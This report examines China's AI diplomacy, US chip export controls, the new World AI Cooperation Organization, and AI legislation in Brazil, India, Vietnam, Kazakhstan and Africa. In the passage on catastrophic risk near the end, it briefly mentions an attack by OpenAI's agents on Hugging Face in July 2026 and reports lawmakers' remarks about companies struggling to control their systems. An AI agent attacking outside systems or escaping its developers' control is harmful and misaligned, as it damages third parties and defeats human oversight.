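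*China Plants The Flag*, in the newsletter aicentral, reports that Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, presented Kimi K3 in July 2026 and promised to publish its full weights on 27 July. Moonshot called it the largest open-weight system ever built, with 2.8 trillion parameters, and its test results came close to those of closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Parameters measure a model's size, not its ability, and a large model is expensive to run. Even at half a byte per parameter, Kimi K3's weights would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, about as much as ten of Nvidia's H200 chips hold. A university in a poor country could download the model for free and still be unable to run it, though smaller open models need much less memory. Lean reports that the Southern campaign networks at the Global Dialogue said open models often depend on closed commercial infrastructure for hosting and distribution.

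China has much less computing power than the United States. In 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI put the American share of the world's AI computing clusters at about 75 per cent and China's at about 15 per cent. Its dataset covered only a fraction of the total. Chinese companies are trying to close the gap with their own hardware. At the same Shanghai conference where Moonshot showed its model, Huawei presented a cluster of 8,192 chips designed to work without American semiconductors.

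Figures on use abroad depend heavily on the measure. Lean cites an analysis by RAND, an American think tank, in which US services received about 93 per cent of visits to the main chatbot websites in August 2025 and Chinese services about 6 per cent. Those figures are more than a year old, and they can understate China's reach because they miss people who use a Chinese model inside a local company's app or on their own machines. Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, instead counted downloads of new open models from Hugging Face. Chinese developers accounted for about 17 per cent in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American developers. This measure can overstate China's reach, since some people may download a model only to try it briefly.

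### How the chip controls work

Since October 2022, sellers have needed a licence from the US Commerce Department to send advanced AI chips to China. The department scores a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. Under the 2023 rules, a data-centre chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a licence, which officials normally refuse. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,980 trillion operations a second on eight-bit numbers, which gives it a score of about 15,800. Nvidia designed a weaker chip for China, the H20, which scores about 2,400. A second test divides the score by the chip's area, to prevent buyers from avoiding the limit by combining many small, efficient chips.

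The rules also cover chips that factories in Taiwan and elsewhere make with American technology, and sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Other controls restrict sales of the machines that make advanced chips. The Netherlands and Japan, which have some of the most important manufacturers of those machines, adopted their own restrictions in 2023. These controls make it difficult for China to produce its own advanced chips.

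Washington has changed course several times since. In April 2025 it required licences for the H20 as well, and in August it agreed to grant them in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In December President Trump said Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the proceeds. In January 2026 a new rule introduced case-by-case review for chips of roughly that level but kept the presumption of refusal for better ones. The November 2026 restriction on remote access tightened the controls again. Chinese companies had been able to use hardware they could not import by renting chips in foreign data centres.

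When it introduced the controls, the department said that China used advanced computing to speed up military planning, carry out surveillance that violated human rights, and develop weapons, including weapons of mass destruction. The best argument for refusing the sale is that a seller cannot check what a chip computes after delivery. China replies that a small group of countries should not control access to technology, according to Outlook Business' *China's New AI Governance Body Explained*.

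Some American statements support Beijing's suspicion that security is not the only motive. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in July 2025 that he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. Taking a share of the revenue from chip sales also weakens the claim that the chips are too dangerous to sell. The security case could still be valid, since a government that expects a military rival to misuse AI has a security reason to want a lead. But Sullivan's statement strongly supports China's claim that the controls protect that lead.

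The controls hold Chinese companies back. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. But the Chinese government wants independence from foreign chips as well as access to them. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had made for the Chinese market.

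Lifting the controls on China would do little directly for most of the Group of 77. High prices and unreliable electricity are bigger obstacles for a university in Lesotho than the need for an American licence. But two American measures gave other countries a reason to share China's objection. A January 2025 rule would have capped the number of advanced chips that most countries, including India and Brazil, could buy, while exempting 18 close allies and partners. The Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025, before companies had to comply. That same month, the Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break US export rules. A Malaysian deputy minister then announced a national AI project that would run on Huawei chips, but her office soon withdrew the statement. Jia Guide's complaint about countries being "coerced into taking sides" fits that episode better than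 it fits the ban on selling chips to China.

China also uses export controls to pressure its rivals. Since August 2023 it has required licences for gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers need. In October 2025 it announced that some foreign products would need Chinese permission if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of their value. That rule extended China's authority to goods made abroad, as the American chip rules do. China suspended it the following month under a trade truce.

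Kimi K3 exceeds the parameter threshold in the AI export controls that China proposed in October 2026, although the exemption for open-source technology should cover it. A closed successor might need a licence.

### What China offers

China announced an AI capacity-building plan at the UN in September 2024. China promised to run ten training programmes, mainly for developing countries, by the end of 2025, and offered to cooperate on infrastructure, industrial uses, AI literacy, data and safety. China and Zambia also set up a group of countries at the UN to promote this kind of help.

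The Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 has 13 points, covering subjects such as computing power, open-source development, data, energy use and technical standards. It supports the UN's Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue. China also asks governments to grade risks, share information about threats and prepare for emergencies, but the plan does not commit anyone to a specific risk threshold or amount of funding. China released it three days after the White House published its AI Action Plan, which promoted deregulation and exports of American technology.

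Xi Jinping made more measurable promises in Shanghai in July 2026, according to an AI-generated summary published by Caixin Global (2026), a Chinese business outlet. Over five years, China would provide 5,000 training places for developing countries and install its Mazu weather-warning system in 30 countries. It would also open AI application centres with regional groups, including the African Union, the Arab League and the Southeast Asian bloc ASEAN.

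If China divided the 5,000 places equally among the members of the Group of 77, each country would get seven or eight a year. That could make a real difference to a small regulator that needs a few officials who know how to test a model, but it is very small compared with Pakistan's target of a million AI professionals.

| Offer | Promise | Evidence of delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Open models | Companies share models for free use | Many are available; users must find the computing power |
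| 2024 capacity-building plan | Ten training programmes by the end of 2025 | Workshops took place in Shanghai and Beijing, but attendance says little about skills gained |
| 2025 action plan | Cooperation in 13 areas | Few commitments specific enough to check |
| Xi's pledges of 2026 | 5,000 training places, regional centres, weather warnings in 30 countries | The five-year period has only begun |
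| World AI Cooperation Organization | A permanent body for cooperation | Governments have signed its founding agreement |

China's companies have so far delivered more than its government programmes. Their open models reach people whose governments have no agreement with Beijing, but recipients still have to pay for the most expensive part of using AI.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the Shanghai conference in July 2025. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* described the proposal as a counterweight to Western rule-making, with standards on safety, ethics and interoperability. For a year, no country formally announced that it would join. Then 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Reuters'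 *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* (2026). The delay followed by a sudden joint signing suggests that China persuaded many of them in private.

Twelve of the founders are Asian, ten are African, and the others are Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua and Venezuela. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed on 30 and 31 July. Their signatures brought the total to 37.

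SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* repeats a Chinese research centre's estimate that these countries have nearly half the world's people. Current population figures put the share closer to two-fifths, and China alone accounts for over 40 per cent of that share. Fewer than a quarter of the Group of 77's members had signed by the end of July. The signatories included Kenya, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa, but not India, Nigeria, Egypt or Bangladesh.

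WAICO will have a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat in Shanghai that carries them out, according to SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese technical standards. The Council can set up working groups and admit outside governments and international organisations as observers. Any state may join, which on paper answers the charge that China has built an exclusive group of its own, although no major Western power has signed. SESEC describes WAICO as developing countries' counterpart to the Global Partnership on AI, which grew up around the OECD's principles.

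WAICO is independent of the UN, though *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, stresses that it follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Its functions include harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source development, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a communications body of mostly post-Soviet states. These functions do not include inspecting companies, licensing models or stopping dangerous training runs. WAICO's stated aims include reducing risks and promoting safe AI, but its three work priorities are building capacity, matching suppliers with users, and supporting the UN's role.

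SESEC's outline gives neither the Council's voting rules nor a scale of contributions, and both would affect how much control China has. An organisation in Shanghai that relied on Chinese money could give every member an equal vote and still spend most of its time on what Beijing wanted to fund. Members could reduce that risk by paying regular contributions, but then the poorest would be paying for a body they joined partly to get help. WAICO was still settling its leadership when SESEC described it.

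### What recipients want from China

Several leaders at the Shanghai conference were specific about what they hoped to gain. Hun Manet of Cambodia wanted developing countries to have wider access to advanced models and computing power, and said AI should be a bridge instead of a geopolitical divide. Kassym-Jomart Tokayev of Kazakhstan offered to host WAICO's office for Central Asia and proposed a "digital bridge" with China. He also said governance had to cover the whole supply chain, from semiconductors to ethics. These leaders were guests of the Chinese government, so open criticism was unlikely, but their requests are still useful evidence of what they wanted. In the passages that Caixin Global summarises, both asked for technology or investment, and neither complained about safety rules.

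Addamah (2026) reports in *Ethiopia Joins World AI Cooperation Organization as Founding Member* that Ethiopia's technology ministry presented membership in the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) as part of its growing commitment to AI and of stronger partnerships abroad. Countries that join China's organisation can also join others. Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya signed both the WAICO agreement and the declaration from India's AI summit. For such governments, signing both looks more like a way to collect offers than a decision to take China's side.

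Thailand's prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, attended the conference although his country was not a founding member of the new organisation. He welcomed China's participation in a Thai platform for sharing intelligence across borders, and wanted to use AI to combat online fraud and human trafficking. Thailand can evidently cooperate with China on problems it already faces without joining the organisation.

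India did not join. *The geopolitics of AI* (2026), an opinion piece in The Week, suggests security concerns and India's other alignments as possible reasons. It also warns that India could lose influence over rules its BRICS partners develop together, since many of them joined. Seven of the ten countries usually counted as full BRICS members, including China, had signed by the end of July. India's absence shows why it is difficult to treat China as the spokesman of the developing world. India shares much of the complaint about denied technology, but it wants to provide models, training and leadership itself.

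António Guterres attended the signing, which gave WAICO some international standing. He praised China's open models and said open source was essential to making AI accessible. He also asked for standards for testing models, identifying risks and assigning liability that different countries would recognise, and warned that a few early movers could capture AI's benefits. China, his host, is an early mover, so the warning applies to it as well as to the United States.

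### Solidarity, sales and rules

China says it wants AI to benefit every country. The best evidence of this solidarity is help that continues where China has little to sell, such as weather warnings for poor states or training for their officials. An Asian diplomat told Reuters that China had been "making inroads" in Southeast Asia through capacity-building and "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries", according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The word "portrays" suggests some reserve, but "making inroads" indicates that the help is real enough to win China influence.

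A commercial motive is just as plausible. WAICO is supposed to match suppliers with users and to advance "AI+", China's slogan for putting AI into the rest of the economy. China has far more suppliers than any other member, so Chinese companies should gain most from this. SESEC notes the resemblance to the Belt and Road Initiative, through which Chinese companies built ports, railways and networks abroad. Free models can also be good business. A company short of chips cannot serve millions of foreign customers from its own data centres, but it can publish a model for them to run on their own computing power. Those customers may then buy its other services, or at least not buy from its American competitors.

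SESEC also interprets WAICO as the product of a long Chinese effort to build an alternative system of governance instead of accepting existing rules. If dozens of countries adopt technical standards that Chinese companies already meet, those companies gain the same kind of advantage in those countries' markets that Chinese diplomats accuse incumbents of seeking. SESEC leaves open whether WAICO will accommodate different approaches or lead its members to adopt Chinese ones, and no standard adopted so far shows which is happening.

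Western bodies left China an opening on development. aicentral describes a June 2026 academic study that compared WAICO with 15 other AI governance institutions and found that none of the eight Western or like-minded ones put development at the centre of its agenda. Whatever Beijing's reasons for inviting them, governments that mainly want computing power or a model that works in their languages therefore had few other places to seek help outside the UN.

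A mixture of motives explains this record better than any single motive. Solidarity alone would not require matching users with suppliers, and China would hardly need an intergovernmental council if its policy were purely commercial. The balance could become clearer if WAICO publishes its accounts and procurement rules. Courses that taught officials to compare American, Chinese and local systems would support the claim of solidarity, while courses that used only Huawei equipment would look like marketing. The outcome of a standards proposal that most members wanted and China opposed would also be revealing.

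The United States also serves its own interests through the help it offers. Its 2025 plan aimed to export American chips, models and software as complete packages. Recipients have good reason to read the contracts in China's programmes carefully, because China has a commercial interest in them, but that interest doesn't show that American programmes would serve recipients better.

### Whether Chinese suppliers would create a new dependence

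The risk of depending on China varies with what a country takes from it. Suppose Kenya's health ministry downloads an open Chinese model, adapts it to Swahili and runs it on its own servers. If relations with Beijing worsen, China cannot take the model back, and the ministry can replace it with another open model at moderate cost. The ministry would still rely on foreign developers for new versions, and it might have to correct answers that the model learned under Chinese content rules. But it would have more control than American companies give when they offer their best models only as online services.

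If the ministry instead rents a Chinese cloud service or builds a data centre around Huawei chips, switching suppliers later becomes much harder. Engineers have to learn the supplier's software and rewrite programs for its hardware. Spare parts and security updates come from one company, which must obey its own government. An American supplier poses the same problem. The American controls show that a government may cut off customers for political reasons, and Beijing could use its proposed export licences in the same way.

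A country can still be better off with two suppliers than with one. The ministry could ask for lower prices, local data storage or a right to inspect the system, and go to the competitor if the first company refused. This works only while the ministry can switch and neither government punishes it for its choice. The Commerce Department's warning about Huawei chips made that choice riskier, and a WAICO standard that only Chinese equipment met would do the same.

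Few small states have enough engineers to evaluate two rival systems properly. Training a country to test any supplier's model would therefore make it more independent than giving it free access to one supplier's products. The training would also help the country judge American and Chinese developers' safety claims for itself.

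## AI laws in Brazil, India and other developing states

Countries that buy their AI from American or Chinese companies can still regulate its use within their borders. Vietnam and Kazakhstan have passed AI laws. Brazil has spent more than three years on a detailed bill that is not yet law, and India relies mostly on laws it wrote for other purposes. Nearly all these rules protect the people an AI system directly affects, such as job applicants or hospital patients. Few address catastrophic risk.

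### How Brazil's bill sorts AI systems

Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of Brazil's Senate, introduced Bill 2338/2023, which was based on a year's work by a committee of jurists. *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* (Zanatta and Rielli, 2024) gives a detailed English account of the text that the Senate's AI committee approved. Zanatta and Rielli's organisation, Data Privacy Brasil, contributed to the jurists' text and campaigned for the bill, so they are not neutral.

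Brazil's AI bill has three levels of risk. It would ban uses with "excessive" risk, including universal social scoring by the state, predicting whether a person will commit a crime, most live facial recognition in public places, and autonomous weapons. The weapons ban is consistent with Brazil's sponsorship of the 2025 UN resolution on autonomous weapons. But the bill exempts systems made only for national defence, so the ban may not bind the armed forces.

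A dozen uses would count as high-risk, including recruitment, university admissions, medical diagnosis, self-driving cars and the control of water or electricity networks. If software turned down a job applicant, she could ask for an explanation, contest the decision and have a person review it. Companies responsible for high-risk systems would have to assess their effects on fundamental rights before putting them on the market, and publish the conclusions. Other systems would count as low-risk, and the companies responsible for them would have few duties. Companies would classify their own systems, according to FIEMG's *Privacidade em Pauta* (2025), a guide from the industry federation of the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais.

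Article 30 of the Brazilian bill adds duties for general-purpose and generative systems that pose "systemic risk". Their developers would have to document the tests they ran to find foreseeable risks and give clear instructions to companies that build on the system. According to DataGuidance, the bill defines systemic risk as potential adverse effects with a significant impact on "individual and social fundamental rights", whereas EU law uses the phrase to refer to the most capable models. The Brazilian definition could arguably cover a pandemic caused by AI, as a violation of the right to life, but it doesn't mention dangerous capabilities or set a threshold for computing power.

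Zanatta and Rielli say the bill would forbid selling an app that helped young people make harmful chemicals at home. The prohibition they cite covers systems meant to induce harmful behaviour, so it would be harder to apply to a general-purpose chatbot that helped a terrorist design a pathogen. The bill also exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, which leaves the same gap for unreleased models as China's chatbot rules.

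The bill's maximum fine is R$50 million or 2 per cent of turnover, according to the law firm Dannemann Siemsen's *Approval of the Artificial Intelligence bill by the Brazilian Senate* (2024). Only the turnover-based fine would be significant for a company that earns tens of billions of dollars a year. The data protection authority, ANPD, would coordinate enforcement with existing regulators for health, telecommunications, banking and other sectors, and would act on its own where a field has no regulator. It would therefore probably oversee frontier models, although its expertise is in personal data.

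### What the Senate weakened

Google, Meta and the national industry confederation were among the bill's opponents, according to Brasil de Fato. Their opposition counts against the gatekeeping objection, since companies that expected strict rules to protect them from competitors would have less reason to fight them. Diário do Nordeste's *Projetos sobre IA ganham força no Congresso* reports that Alisson Possa, a professor of digital law, still warned that global technology companies must not be able to use restrictions as barriers to Brazilian ones. This is the weaker form of the objection, and he proposed pairing regulation with incentives for national technology.

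Senado Federal's *Ata da 24ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial* (2024) records the last round of changes, which the rapporteur, Eduardo Gomes, listed on 5 December 2024. He had removed the systems that internet platforms use from the high-risk list. Regulators could no longer cite risks to the democratic process or the integrity of information to add new uses to that list. He had also made the preliminary assessment, in which a company determines how risky its system is, good practice rather than a requirement. An earlier round had removed rules on mass layoffs and on workers' participation in impact assessments.

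Gomes also deleted Article 31, which would have required every developer of generative AI to identify and reduce reasonably foreseeable risks before selling a system, including risks to fundamental rights and the environment. Of the provisions the Senate cut, it came closest to a general duty to make models safe before release. Gomes cited freedom of expression, because the article also covered the integrity of information and opponents feared that officials would use such language to control speech. He did not argue that the duty was too expensive or the danger exaggerated.

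Some provisions survived the same pressure. Gomes kept the list of high-risk uses open, so regulators can add to it if they give reasons. He argued that a closed list would give an unfair advantage to companies whose risky products were not on it. He also rejected amendments to limit the duties that apply to general-purpose systems.

### A bill that is still a bill

Brazil's Senate approved the AI bill on 10 December 2024. A special committee of the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, held 12 public hearings between May and September 2025, according to Data Privacy Brasil (2025). In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote pending an agreement with the Senate, according to Lins's *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (2026). A month later Congress postponed it again, until after the October elections. In the meantime companies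 had to follow the electoral court's strict rules on AI, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026).

On 5 November 2026 the committee was still waiting for its rapporteur's opinion and no vote was scheduled, according to *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026), an article that The Rio Times' automated system produced from the Chamber's records. Most of the law would take effect 730 days after publication, so even if the Chamber accepted the Senate's text unchanged, companies would not have to follow the main rules before the end of 2028.

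The Chamber's rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, takes loss of control seriously. According to Correio Braziliense's *Regulação da IA é principal desafio, afirma Aguinaldo Ribeiro* (2026), he told a conference on 11 November that leaders of large AI companies were worried about it and that some companies had trouble controlling their own systems. He also said that ordinary legislation could not keep up with the technology, and called for flexible governance models that could be updated often. But any change he makes sends the bill back to the Senate, so adding a new duty for frontier models would cause a delay, which he has been trying to avoid.

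### Lula's speech and the competition bill

President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva told the UN in September 2026 that failing to regulate big technology companies and AI would be an unforgivable omission. In September 2025, his government had proposed bill 4675/2025 on the companies' market power. The Chamber of Deputies passed it by 311 votes to 160 on 3 December 2026, and it now goes to the Senate, according to Jornal do Brasil's *Câmara aprova projeto que cria regras para big techs e mercado digital* (2026).

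The competition authority, Cade, could designate a company as "systemically relevant" and then impose specific duties on it, such as letting customers take their data elsewhere or not favouring its own products. In mid-November a company had to meet a revenue threshold and four of six other criteria, such as control of large amounts of data, according to Diario de Pernambuco's *Votação do PL das big techs deverá ficar para a próxima semana* (2026). Jornal do Brasil reports that the version the Chamber passed raised the number of criteria a company must meet at once from four to six, so fewer companies are likely to qualify.

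The bill covers cloud computing, so it could help Brazilian developers who rent computing power from an American company that also competes with them. This addresses part of Lula's complaint about the power of a handful of companies. He also condemned a race without ethical boundaries, but neither bill would slow that race or require a lab to prove that its next model is safe.

The government's record on the AI bill is less clear. It did not write the bill, and Zanatta and Rielli thought it had "possibly" supported an attempt to weaken the article that lets regulators add new high-risk uses. If they are right, Lula's officials were softer on AI companies in Brasília than he was in New York. But Zanatta and Rielli were campaigning on the bill at the time, and they do not name a ministry or an official.

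### India's guidelines

India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology published the non-binding *India AI Governance Guidelines* in November 2025. The guidelines conclude that India does not need a separate AI law yet, because its laws on information technology, data protection, consumers and crime already cover many of the harms. One of their seven principles is "innovation over restraint". They also recommend a national database of AI incidents and voluntary commitments from companies.

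India's guidelines name loss of control as a risk, along with malicious use, discrimination and threats to national security, so officials were aware of these dangers when they decided against new legal duties. A 2005 act on weapons of mass destruction would allow India to prosecute someone who used a chatbot to develop a biological weapon, but it does not require the chatbot's developer to check in advance whether the model could help.

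India's AI Safety Institute, which the government announced in January 2025, could do some of that checking. It is a network of universities and research bodies that develops tests and tools suited to the country's languages and conditions. Its early projects included detecting deepfakes and reducing bias. It has no power to delay a model's release or make a foreign company hand over a model.

India briefly took a stricter approach in 2024. On 1 March, the IT ministry told platforms to get government permission before offering "under-tested" or unreliable AI models to Indian users. After start-ups and investors protested, the ministry dropped the requirement two weeks later and instead asked for labels warning that such models could be wrong. The government was worried mainly about biased or false political answers before a general election, so the episode shows little about its views on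 catastrophic risk.

India has binding rules on synthetic content, introduced through amendments to its rules for online platforms that took effect on 20 February 2026. The amendments require clear labels and embedded data on AI-generated images, video and audio, and large social media companies must ask users to declare such material. Platforms have three hours, down from 36, to remove illegal content after an order from a court or the government. An earlier draft would have required each label to cover a tenth of the image, but the government dropped that requirement.

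A member of India's parliament introduced an Artificial Intelligence (Ethics and Accountability) Bill in December 2025 as a private member's bill, without government sponsorship. Parliament has not enacted a private member's bill since 1970, so this one is weak evidence of where Indian law is going.

This record fits India's claim at the UN that each nation may shape its own AI ecosystem. India has used that freedom to regulate lightly, apart from online content, and to pay for Indian models and computing power. The claim would face a harder test if another government asked India to hold back a model for safety reasons. India has no domestic rule to cite in reply, so it would have to accept the foreign standard, write its own or refuse.

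### Vietnam and Kazakhstan

Vietnam's National Assembly passed an AI law on 10 December 2025, which took effect on 1 March 2026. The law defines three levels of risk. High-risk systems are those that could seriously harm life, health, people's rights or national security, and their suppliers must show that the systems meet official requirements before use. Medium-risk systems are those that could mislead users who don't realise they are dealing with AI. Everything else is low-risk. A separate article lists prohibited acts, such as using AI to deceive or manipulate people.

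Vietnam's AI law sorts systems by risk, much as the European Union's does, and the Ministry of Science and Technology is in charge of it. Systems already in use before March 2026 have a year to comply, or 18 months in health, education and finance, so officials can't yet fully enforce the law against many companies. Vietnam had already written the law when it joined China's World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2026.

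Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, signed the country's AI law in November 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The law sets three levels of risk. It bans systems that manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities, restricts emotion recognition and live biometric identification, and requires labels on synthetic content. A new Ministry of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Development both oversees and promotes AI. In Shanghai, Tokayev called for governance to cover the whole supply chain, but the law deals mostly with systems that people in Kazakhstan own or use.

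Both laws could apply to a dangerous model. Vietnam's would treat a system that threatened national security as high-risk, regardless of the computing power used to build it. But neither law has a separate tier for frontier models, and a regulator who wanted to know whether a chatbot could help with a pathogen would have to derive the test from the law's general wording.

### African strategies

The African Union's Executive Council endorsed a *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* in July 2024. The strategy, which runs to 2030, recommends that the union's 55 members build skills and infrastructure, attract investment, work together and reduce AI's risks. It is not binding, and it affects law mainly by encouraging governments to write national strategies and then laws.

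Kenya published a national AI strategy for 2025–2030 in March 2025. Nigeria has one too, and its lawmakers have considered a digital economy bill that would give regulators powers over AI. The strategies show what the two governments want to prioritize, but they don't legally bind companies.

Kenya and Nigeria have used older laws against large technology ventures. In August 2023 Kenya suspended Worldcoin, a project co-founded by Sam Altman of OpenAI that paid people to have their irises scanned. In May 2025 a Kenyan court ordered Worldcoin to delete the data it had collected there. Nigeria's consumer protection agency fined Meta $220 million in 2024 for privacy and competition violations, and a tribunal upheld the fine. An African state without an AI law may therefore still be able to punish a company for how it handles people's data.

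| State or body | Legal status | Risk tiers | Duties for frontier models | Enforcement body | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Bill; only the Senate has passed it | Excessive, high, low | Documentation for general-purpose systems with "systemic risk" to rights | ANPD with sector regulators (proposed) | No |
| India | Non-binding guidelines; binding rules on synthetic content | None in law | None; voluntary commitments | Existing regulators | Content rules since February 2026 |
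| Vietnam | Law | High, medium, low | No separate tier | Ministry of Science and Technology | March 2026, with transition periods |
| Kazakhstan | Law | High, medium, minimal | No separate tier | Ministry of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Development | January 2026 |
| Kenya | Strategy; data protection law | None in law | None | Data protection commissioner, for personal data | Strategy is not binding |
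| Nigeria | Strategy; draft legislation | None in law | None | Data and consumer agencies, for existing law | Strategy is not binding |
| African Union | Continental strategy | None | None | None | Not binding |

### Why few of the rules cover catastrophic risk

The simplest explanation is that these governments care more about other things. Brazil's debate supports this, since senators argued over copyright, free speech and jobs. Musicians and actors, including Caetano Veloso and Fernanda Torres, signed a letter in favour of the bill because it protected their work. Senator Randolfe Rodrigues called AI a demon that the law could bring under control, but he feared manipulation and lies. India's government knew about the risk of losing control of AI and chose not to legislate on it.

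These texts also predate the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026, which made the danger more concrete. The Brazilian Senate voted in 2024, and India, Vietnam and Kazakhstan settled their texts in the last two months of 2025. The texts therefore show what governments considered urgent before the attack, and Ribeiro's remarks in November suggest that those priorities may be changing.

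A lack of frontier developers only partly explains why developing states have no binding tests for catastrophic risk. Kenya cannot order a pause in training when nobody trains a frontier model there, but it could set conditions for selling models on its territory, as the European Union does for American companies. China has several leading developers and still has no published, binding test for catastrophic risk, so having such companies is not enough to produce one. A lack of bargaining power may matter more. Leaving India would be costly for OpenAI, but the company could withdraw from a small market rather than run an extra test for it.

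Limited capacity is a good explanation for why the poorest states require no tests of AI models, but a weak one for why India requires none, since India has many more engineers than most countries and an institute to organise them. Testing whether a model can help make a pathogen takes biologists, secure computers and access that a developer may refuse. The Worldcoin and Meta cases needed lawyers and investigators instead. Brazil's ANPD also acted against Meta in July 2024, when it stopped the company from training AI on Brazilians' personal data. It lifted the ban in August after Meta agreed to changes.

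A government short of experts could also write a rule that is easier to enforce, requiring any company that sells a frontier model in the country to hand over the safety tests it has already run elsewhere and to report serious incidents within a few days. A regulator with a handful of staff could check whether the documents had arrived, though not whether the tests were any good. Brazil's Article 30 does part of this.

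Priorities are the best single explanation for Brazil and India, which have large markets and enough skilled people to ask for more. For Kenya, Nigeria and smaller states, all three explanations probably apply, and it is impossible to tell from their laws which matters most. Developing countries are not the only ones without a frontier rule. Japan's 2025 AI law has no penalties, although Japan belongs to the G7 and has signed most of the international safety statements.
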